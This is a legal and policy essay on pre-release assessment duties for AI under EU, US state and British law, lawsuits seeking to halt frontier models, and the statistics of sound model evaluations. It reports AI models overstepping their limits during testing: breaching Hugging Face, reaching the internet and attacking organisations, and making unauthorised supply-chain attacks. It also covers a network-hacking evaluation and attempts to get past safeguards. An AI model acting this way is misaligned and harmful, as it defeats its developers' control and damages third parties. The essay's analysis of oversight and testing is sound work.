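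In the benefits example, the charity could point to its 40 cases and to research showing that similar tools had been biased. The agency would then have to produce its error rates. If they were equal, the claim would probably end there, but rates of 11% and 1% would give the charity the evidence it lacked.

When someone withholds an answer she knows, it is reasonable to suspect that the answer would hurt her case. That inference is much weaker when an agency has never measured its tool's errors, because it has no result to hide. The missing figures do show that the agency failed to inquire, so *Tameside* or the equality duty is a better basis for the claim than an inference of bias.

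Sales does not define how strong the signs of a fault must be. If judges demanded proof of a pattern in the results, claimants would need the records they were asking for, and nobody could use the rule before launch. Credible evidence that similar tools have failed should be enough, because an authority that has tested its own tool properly can answer with little extra work.

Sales went further in the 2024 paper, suggesting that if an authority cannot explain how a system works, courts may have to presume that the decision under challenge was unlawful and require an official to make it again. He did not repeat this in 2025. Such a presumption would give authorities a strong reason to avoid tools they do not understand, but when it applied would depend on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a random forest can describe its inputs, training data and error rates, but would find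 it much harder to give a short reason for one result. If courts demanded such a reason every time, they might rule out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials who would replace it.

The 2024 paper also suggested that courts try to get both sides to agree on a statement of how the system behaves. In a footnote to both texts, Sales mentions a more ambitious idea from an article he wrote in 2020, that courts could refer cases with possible systemic faults to an expert commission. The commission could examine code and measure how often a tool goes wrong, which judges are poorly equipped to do.

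Sales's proposals would make it easier to find out what a system does, but a claimant would still need a legal ground on which those facts matter. Error rates could help her prove discrimination or a disproportionate interference with privacy, but would help much less if, like Thompson and Carlo, she argued only that the written policy was unlawful. The proposals therefore don't imply that Sales, who co-wrote *R (A)*, now favours a general power to review whole systems for unfairness.

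## Legal duties to assess AI before release and who can enforce them

A claimant who cannot see inside an algorithm is in a better position if the law requires a written assessment of its risks. The High Court of Kenya quashed the Huduma card decision because the required assessment did not exist, without deciding whether the card was dangerous. Newer laws create similar duties for AI, some for the public bodies that use it and others for the companies that build it. The usefulness of these duties to an outsider depends on whether the assessment must come before release, whether the public can read it, and whether a person or group that has suffered no harm can enforce them.

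### Data protection assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess high-risk processing of personal data before it starts. The assessment must describe what the organisation plans to do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before going ahead.

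The duty depends on the use of personal data, not the release of a product. An agency that links its old files to build a benefits tool is already processing people's data, so it may need an assessment long before the tool flags anybody. The same is true of a company that trains a chatbot on people's posts.

The GDPR does not require the organisation to publish the assessment, although regulators encourage publishing a summary. A regulator can demand to see the whole document, which sometimes delays a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of its chatbot, Bard, after the Irish regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google released Bard there a month later.

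Individuals can complain to the regulator or go to court, but only about data relating to them. The GDPR also lets each member state allow non-profit groups to act without instructions from any individual. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case between a German consumer federation and Meta, that such a group need not identify anyone whose data the company had misused, as long as the processing is liable to affect people's rights. A group in a country that has adopted this option can therefore sue before anyone has suffered harm, but its claim must concern actual processing, not just a plan.

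### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than Article 35 does, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

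High-risk systems include many that public bodies use to make decisions about benefits, asylum, policing and education. A company that develops one will have to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and, before selling it, test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The company must then carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the developer does this assessment itself. It signs a declaration, keeps the technical file for ten years and shows it to the authorities if they ask.

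A public body that uses such a system must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer and how staff will supervise the system. It sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. A summary goes into a public EU database, but only the authorities can see entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control.

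Anyone who has reason to think somebody has broken the Act may complain to the national authority, without showing any harm or connection to the system. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a ruling. Consumer organisations have a stronger legal option against companies. The Act's rules fall under an EU directive that lets approved organisations seek an injunction against practices that may harm consumers, without proving that anyone has lost anything. That directive covers traders, so it would not help a group trying to stop a government agency from screening benefit claimants with AI.

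The Act also may not cover every tool like the benefits agency's. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate eligibility for benefits or help to revoke or reclaim them, but an agency could say that its tool only selects files for an official to read. Systems that follow rules written entirely by people may not count as AI at all. By the State's account, SyRI added up points for indicators chosen in advance, so a system like it might fall outside the Act even though a court found that SyRI violated human rights. The high-risk rules also mostly don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the developer later changes the design significantly, though public bodies must eventually make theirs comply. The delay therefore gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027.

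One amendment could make testing easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new regulation extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. If an agency has not tested its tool for bias because it avoids recording ethnicity, it will now find it harder to blame data protection law.

### General-purpose models and the Commission

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Developers of models powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

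OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies have signed a code of practice that details the duties. Signatories promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of the most powerful models before putting that model on the market. The public may see only a summary of the report, or in some cases nothing.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outsiders have very little power to enforce the rules. A company that builds products on a model can lodge a formal complaint with the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Office warnings. A civil-rights group can write to the Commission, as anyone can,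 but the Act gives the group no way to compel action.

The first test of these powers concerns two incidents during model testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

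In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the research exemption covers testing

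The companies have a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not cover the two incidents, because it does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources disagreed with the companies' argument and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

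Both positions have support in the Act. The exemption is broad and expressly mentions testing. But the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If the exemption removed everything that happens before release, the reference to development would cover little. The two provisions could be reconciled if a company that releases a model must then account for the risks it ran in developing it. On that reading, a company is answerable for a dangerous test if the model later goes on sale, but perhaps not if it keeps the model for its own use.

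The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition is a poor fit for a model that breaks into another company's computers, because such an escape is neither planned nor the model's intended purpose. It may matter more whether either company had already released the model involved, because the exemption covers only activity before release.

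A duty to assess a model before release does not protect people whom the model harms while its developer is still testing it. A company could also avoid the duty indefinitely by using its best model only internally.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, directly covers internal use. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it is using internally will get around its controls. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a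 non-public summary of its assessments of internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They too must publish a safety framework, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it also requires annual independent audits of these developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

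The published documents differ in value as evidence. A framework is the company's own promise about the methods it will use. A report on a particular model is the company's account of what it found. An audit is done by an outsider, but if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, the company can pass by following an undemanding one. An annual audit also doesn't have to come before a release, so a company audited in January could release a model in February that no auditor examines for eleven months.

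California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make biological weapons. A model that treats disabled benefit claimants unfairly thousands of times would not meet that definition, so the law would not help most of the claimants in the cases on screening tools. Developers may not even have to report a model that escapes their control and breaks into another company's systems, because one part of the law's definition of an incident counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in normally causes neither.

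In California, the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. An employee can sue if her company punishes her for reporting a danger, but the law gives members of the public no right to sue. New York and probably Illinois also rely on public enforcement, and New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

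California's Unfair Competition Law may fill part of this gap. It lets private claimants ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and courts often allow this even when the statute the business broke gives private people no right to sue. Only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, but a group could argue that it is seeking an order rather than a penalty. A suit to make a company publish a missing risk report would be a modest test of that argument.

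### British duties and the transparency standard

Britain relies mainly on duties that bind public bodies. The public sector equality duty applies both before and after an authority adopts a tool (*Bridges*), but it does not prescribe a particular form of assessment. Public bodies in Scotland must publish their assessments of new policies, and those in Wales must do so if the likely impact is substantial. Public bodies in England have no general duty to publish theirs, but people can request them under freedom of information law.

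This is nevertheless the easiest of these duties for someone who has not been harmed to enforce, because a group with relevant expertise can apply for judicial review. It binds a company that develops a model only if the company is carrying out a public function.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires publication but not an assessment. It is a template in which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff supervise it and which impact assessments they have done. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 and later for some other national bodies, but through policy, not statute. Local councils and police forces can choose to use it. Departments publish a record once a tool is in use or on trial with the public, so the record may come too late for a challenge before launch.

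The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. They have published more since, but the published records don't show how many tools remain unrecorded. English judges expect public bodies to follow their own policies unless they have a good reason not to, so a claimant might ask a court to make a department comply, but she would first have to find out that the unrecorded tool existed.

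| Duty | Finished before release? | Published? | Can an unharmed outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes, before processing starts | No | In some countries, a non-profit group can |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Partly, as a summary in a database | Anyone can complain; consumer groups can sue companies |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, but its reach over internal tests is disputed | At most a summary | No, only the Commission |
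| California, SB 53 | Yes | Framework and summaries | Not directly; perhaps through the Unfair Competition Law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Framework | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Audits are annual, not tied to a release | Framework | Probably not |
| British equality duty | Yes, and it continues afterwards | Not generally in England | Yes, by judicial review |
| British transparency standard | No | Yes | Perhaps, as a breach of published policy |

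### Suits to stop a model

Some claimants have asked courts to stop AI companies directly, without arguing that an assessment was missing. By mid-November 2026, no court had granted any of the American requests described here.

The broadest came on 12 November 2026, when four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a wrong that harms the health or comfort of the community. It lists five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

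- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI as capable as people in general, or far more capable (superintelligence)
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they were themselves injured because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of these models. This argument would probably fail in federal court, since the US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Clapper* and again in 2024, when doctors' groups challenged the approval of an abortion drug. California's courts accept such arguments more readily. A private claimant under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property,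 but in 2023 the California Supreme Court held that staff time can count if an organisation spends it on countering an unlawful practice and not on preparing the lawsuit.

The groups may therefore get a hearing, but they still have to show that the practices are unlawful. The claim about hacking is the easiest, since breaking into computers is generally illegal, although the companies will say that they did not intend it. The claim about superintelligence is much harder because no statute forbids developing it. The evidence so far is mostly past incidents and the executives' own warnings, and a chief executive's embarrassing admission that AI may destroy civilisation does not show that the next model will do so.

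Florida has fewer problems with standing, because its Attorney General sues on behalf of the state. On 1 June, the Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of consumer protection violations and public nuisance. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in its motion, and argues that the company's leaders have themselves called for limits.

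That motion was still pending in November. After Florida filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge would find it very hard to decide whether OpenAI had obeyed such an order. An order to complete and publish a specified test would be easier to supervise, though it would not stop the company from releasing the model afterwards.

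One American request did produce a ruling, but the claimant wanted to preserve an existing model rather than block a new one. In March 2026 Seth Brunell asked the Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model, in which he claimed to have identified four different entities. The court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026) denied his motions the day after he filed them.

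A German case came closer to the kind of early challenge that data protection law allows. In 2025 a consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court heard the claim without requiring a harmed user, but refused the injunction on 23 May, before the training was due to start on 27 May. After a summary examination, it thought Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had done enough to protect users, who could object beforehand.

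## What the rulings imply for evaluations before release

The new AI laws require developers to test their models but mostly let them decide what counts as an adequate test. None of the courts discussed so far had to decide what test would be adequate for a general-purpose model. But their rulings on SyRI, facial recognition and prison risk scores show which kinds of evidence judges trusted, and we can infer from them what a convincing evaluation would contain. This inference draws on several countries and different legal duties, and it is not the law in any of those countries.

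### A standard drawn from the cases

| Requirement | Ruling behind it | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| State the task and the people affected | *Ewert* | The prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check its tools on Indigenous prisoners |
| Test relevant groups separately | *Bridges* | Figures on alerts could not show whether the software was biased without the race and sex of everyone scanned |
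| Let someone independent check the result | SyRI | The law provided no independent review before each project |
| Do not rely on the supplier's word | *Bridges* | The police could not leave their equality duty to the manufacturer |
| Test the human check as well as the model | SyRI, *Bridges* | A human check did not make up for missing information about the system |
| State which later changes require a new test | *Bridges* | The equality duty continues while the system is in use |
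| Record what the tests left out | SyRI | The court had no insight into the State's validation, so it could not rely on it |

A claim that a benefits tool is "98% accurate" would not meet the first requirement. The agency would have to say, for example, that the tool looks for undeclared income among working-age claimants, and that staff tested it on applications from the past two years. A reader could then see that nobody had tested it on pensioners. The groups should include combinations such as Black women, who suffered far more false matches than Black men in the test of the British police database.

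The requirement of an independent check goes furthest beyond the ruling it is based on. The review missing from the SyRI legislation was of whether linking so many files was necessary, not whether the risk model was accurate. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal would have let the police satisfy themselves about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification", so an authority with the right skills could test a product itself. The argument for an outside tester is stronger when the alternative is a tester with a stake in the result. The Hague District Court noted that the members of the SyRI steering group represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and a company about to sell a model has at least as strong an interest in a good result.

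Outside checks are possible even if some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It suggests that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. Letting outsiders read the results is easier than letting them repeat the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy, evidently Anthropic's, at 90% for sharing results with the relevant people but only 50% for replication, because the policy did not require anyone outside the company to reproduce the results.

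Neither court required anyone to measure how well the human check worked. But an authority that relies on its staff to catch the software's mistakes needs some evidence that they do. The benefits tool in the earlier example wrongly flags 1,990 honest claimants. If officials clear 90% of them, 199 people remain wrongly flagged, and if officials clear 60%, 796 do. The agency could estimate the actual rate by slipping 300 flags that it knows to be wrong into the officials' normal work. If they cleared 270, the true rate would probably lie between about 86% and 93%.

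Software also changes after a test. The supplier's witness in *Bridges* said that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, with additional training, so the results of a careful test of one version might not apply to the next. An authority should decide in advance which changes will require a new test, such as a new version, a different threshold, use on a new group of people, or an end to the human check. For a small change, it could first rerun a fixed set of old cases and do a full test only if the results differ.

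Recording the gaps in an evaluation's data helps others judge its conclusion. In *Bridges*, a police officer found no bias but noted whom his figures left out, so the judges could see that his finding went further than his data supported.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times on a task and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and any higher rate would make it smaller. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 trials it is about 1%, which still allows about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

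| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero, but the trials do not establish that. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

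The formula also assumes that each trial provides new information. If the developer wrote 30 questions and rephrased each one ten times, the model might treat all ten versions alike. The test would then be closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound would be about 10%.

Comparing error rates between groups takes more people than many testers might expect. Suppose facial recognition software has a false positive rate of 0.1% for one group and 1% for another. The second group faces ten times the risk, but a test on 100 people from each would produce on average 0.1 errors in the first group and one in the second, with about a 33% chance of no errors at all. If the first group had no errors, the second would need at least six for the difference to be statistically significant by conventional standards, and that would happen in fewer than one test in a thousand.

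With 3,000 people from each group, the tester should see about 3 errors in one group and 30 in the other. If the software treated both groups equally, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 700,000 tests.

Some groups have fewer than 3,000 members available for testing. For those groups, an honest report would state how large a difference the test could have missed.

Testers need not run the same number of trials for every question. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, has published optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but the tester should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops as soon as the figures look good will tend to report a rate that is too low.

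### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large sample does not fix a test that measures the wrong ability. Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing and is close to the validation that was missing in *Ewert*.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing language models. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning,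 so two models could both pass a test of it and behave very differently.

A test can mislead, as in the review's example of benchmarks that reuse questions from mathematics exams taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A developer who tested a benefits assistant only on tidy, complete applications could make the same mistake.

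These percentages describe benchmarks from academic conferences up to 2024, not the tests that companies run before release, which may be better or worse. The figures are also somewhat imprecise, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. Even so, a judge would have good reason to ask for more than a benchmark score.

Difficulty labels can also mislead. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model's predecessor also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This may be chance, or the tasks people find hard may not be the ones a model finds hard. Either way, a developer could not safely assume that a model which fails medium tasks will also fail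 hard ones.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would give outsiders much of what they need to judge such tests. Under it, developers should state which version they tested, which safeguards were active, how many questions and runs they used, and how uncertain the results are. They should also compare the results with human performance or explain why they did not. Finally, they should say what result would have shown their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance. That last item matters most, because it prevents a company from deciding afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. Amsterdam gained this advantage by stating in advance what its welfare model should achieve.

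The standard covers only how well a test is reported. A developer could fill in every item accurately for a test that has little to do with how people will use the model.

### A hacking test and its conditions

A test that the AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026 shows how much a result depends on the test's conditions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy.

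*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the model started on a computer with network access but no login details. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems, and the testers gave it no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs. With 95% confidence, its success rate under these conditions was therefore at least 78%.

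The institute published the conditions along with the result, and each of them limits what the result proves:

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The model's cyber safeguards were off | What a user of the public version could do |
| The network had automatic protection but no security team | Whether the model could avoid detection by people |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Whether the attack would work on a fully protected and updated network |
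| The goal was to obtain one password hash | Whether the model could stay in the network or cause serious damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | How the model would do in a typical company, which has more ways in but is harder to navigate |
| A mistake in the router's settings gave the model extra access | Whether the model could get in from outside |
| The model had one set of tools and a limited budget | How much more it could do with better tools or human help |

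The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a well-protected network if nobody is defending it and the safeguards are off, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the public version is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access for security work. The institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that such evaluations include active defenders.

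A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. One success proves that a model can do something, at least under the test conditions. A failure may mean only that the testers stopped too early or gave poor instructions. The AI Security Institute accepted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". In the institute's April test on an easier network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. With only three attempts, the institute would have had a good chance of seeing no success.

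Someone who wanted to stop the release would therefore need a second test, of how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. A developer who tests only with the safeguards on has the opposite problem. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, the model may look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets past them. When OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability, it expanded its tests of the safeguards instead of waiting for proof. This resembles the reasoning in *Bridges* that a lack of evidence of bias did not excuse a failure to look for it.

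It takes a different kind of test to show what a model will do when nobody asks it to attack anything. In September, the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on.

A claimant who relied on published evidence could not have cited the institute's test before the launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November, four days after the test ended. The institute published its results two weeks after OpenAI's report.

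### Models without a fixed use

The analogy with the court cases is weakest for general-purpose models. The judges in *SyRI* and *Bridges* could say what the system was for, who ran it and whom it affected. A company that releases a chatbot doesn't fully know any of these things. One person may ask the chatbot for a recipe, another may ask for advice about chest pain, and a business may connect it to a payroll system.

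An average failure rate is hard to interpret when failures are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a model are about combining medicines, and the model gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If a developer tests it on 300 randomly chosen questions, there is a 22% chance that it will pass every one. Yet in a million uses it would give 5,000 wrong answers, all of them to people asking about medicines. The developer would have to think of that subject and test it separately.

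Some users will also look for failures on purpose. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard, a test with 300 random attempts would probably find nothing. Someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of success and can then tell others how to do it. The failure rate in ordinary use is nearly irrelevant against such people. Better evidence comes from skilled testers who try to break the safeguards and report how long it took.

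Evaluators face a version of the courts' disagreement about hypothetical uses. Testing a model with its safeguards off is similar to the German constitutional court's approach of judging a power by the most it allows, while testing it as customers will receive it is closer to the approach in *Bridges*. But evaluators can't read a model to find the limits of its abilities, as a judge can read a law to find its limits, and a test shows only some of what the model can do.

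Testing could sensibly be divided between the developer and the organisation that uses the model. The developer can test the uses it advertises and check for serious dangers that do not depend on a particular customer, such as help with hacking or weapons. The organisation can test its own specific use, because it knows the task and the people affected. An agency that uses a chatbot to sort benefit claims has nearly the same knowledge and responsibilities as South Wales Police. Under *Bridges*, it could not satisfy the equality duty by pointing to the developer's safety report, which may not mention benefit claimants.

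This division leaves a gap when there is no such organisation between the developer and the user. A person who asks a chatbot about her medicines does not test it first, and no official checks the answer. It is reasonable to expect the developer to test for uses like this that it can foresee. For uses that nobody foresaw, the requirement to record what the tests left out helps somewhat, because it warns people who are considering relying on the model.

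The rulings rest on duties that bind public bodies but generally not private developers. The standard is therefore fairly close to existing law for an agency that buys a model, but applying it to the company that makes the model is a proposal that legislators, regulators or customers would have to adopt.

### Objections to the standard

Judges decide whether an authority has acted lawfully, not whether its technology is safe. In *Bridges* they did not decide which witness was right about the software, and in SyRI they did not require proof beforehand that the system worked. A model could therefore meet every requirement of a safety standard built on their rulings and still be dangerous. The rulings are still relevant because the requirements address an earlier question that judges deal with constantly, whether the evidence supports the claims made about a system. Legislators or regulators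 have to choose how many failures to tolerate, and neither the rulings nor the standard supplies a figure.

Developers could also satisfy a fixed list with little effort. If 3,000 clean trials became the accepted number, a developer could choose 3,000 easy test questions. The Court of Appeal warned about this when it said that the equality duty was "not a question of ticking boxes". The best protection is to fix the questions developers must answer, but not the tests they run. The standard requires developers to say which task they tested and what they left out, and an independent reviewer can reject a test that has little to do with real use. This protection depends on the reviewer having enough skill, time and independence to refuse, which no list can guarantee.

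Delaying a release can also harm people. Suppose officials wrongly stop 200 benefit payments a month, and a new tool would reduce this to 100. Three months of testing would then mean 300 wrongful stops that the tool could have prevented. If testing had a 10% chance of catching a hidden fault that would otherwise cause 5,000 wrongful stops, it would prevent 500 on average and justify the delay. At 5%, it would prevent only 250, and the agency would do better to launch sooner, perhaps with a small group at first. How much testing is justified therefore depends on how bad a failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it. The equality duty allows for this because it requires reasonable steps.

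Running the tests may be relatively cheap. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 300 such runs would cost roughly $50,000 and could happen at the same time. But the institute needed five months to design, build and secure the network. Preparing tests while developers are still building the model could avoid much of this delay. However, a test can become outdated quickly, and the institute had expected this one to remain hard for much longer.

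The last objection is that a system should perhaps be compared with the people it would replace, not with perfection. An agency that rejects a tool with a 2% error rate might keep officials who get 3% of cases wrong. This is a good reason to measure the officials too, which testers often fail to do. Bean and colleagues found that only about a third of the benchmark papers compared models with people. But the objection doesn't justify less testing, because the agency would need about 3,800 cases decided by the tool and as many decided by officials to have a good chance of showing that 2% is really better than 3%. It would also need to compare the two within each group.

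Some dangers, such as attackers using GPT-6.2 Astra to break into company networks, involve no human process that the model would replace. The useful comparison would then be between what attackers can do with the model and what they can already do without it. According to Zorz, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.
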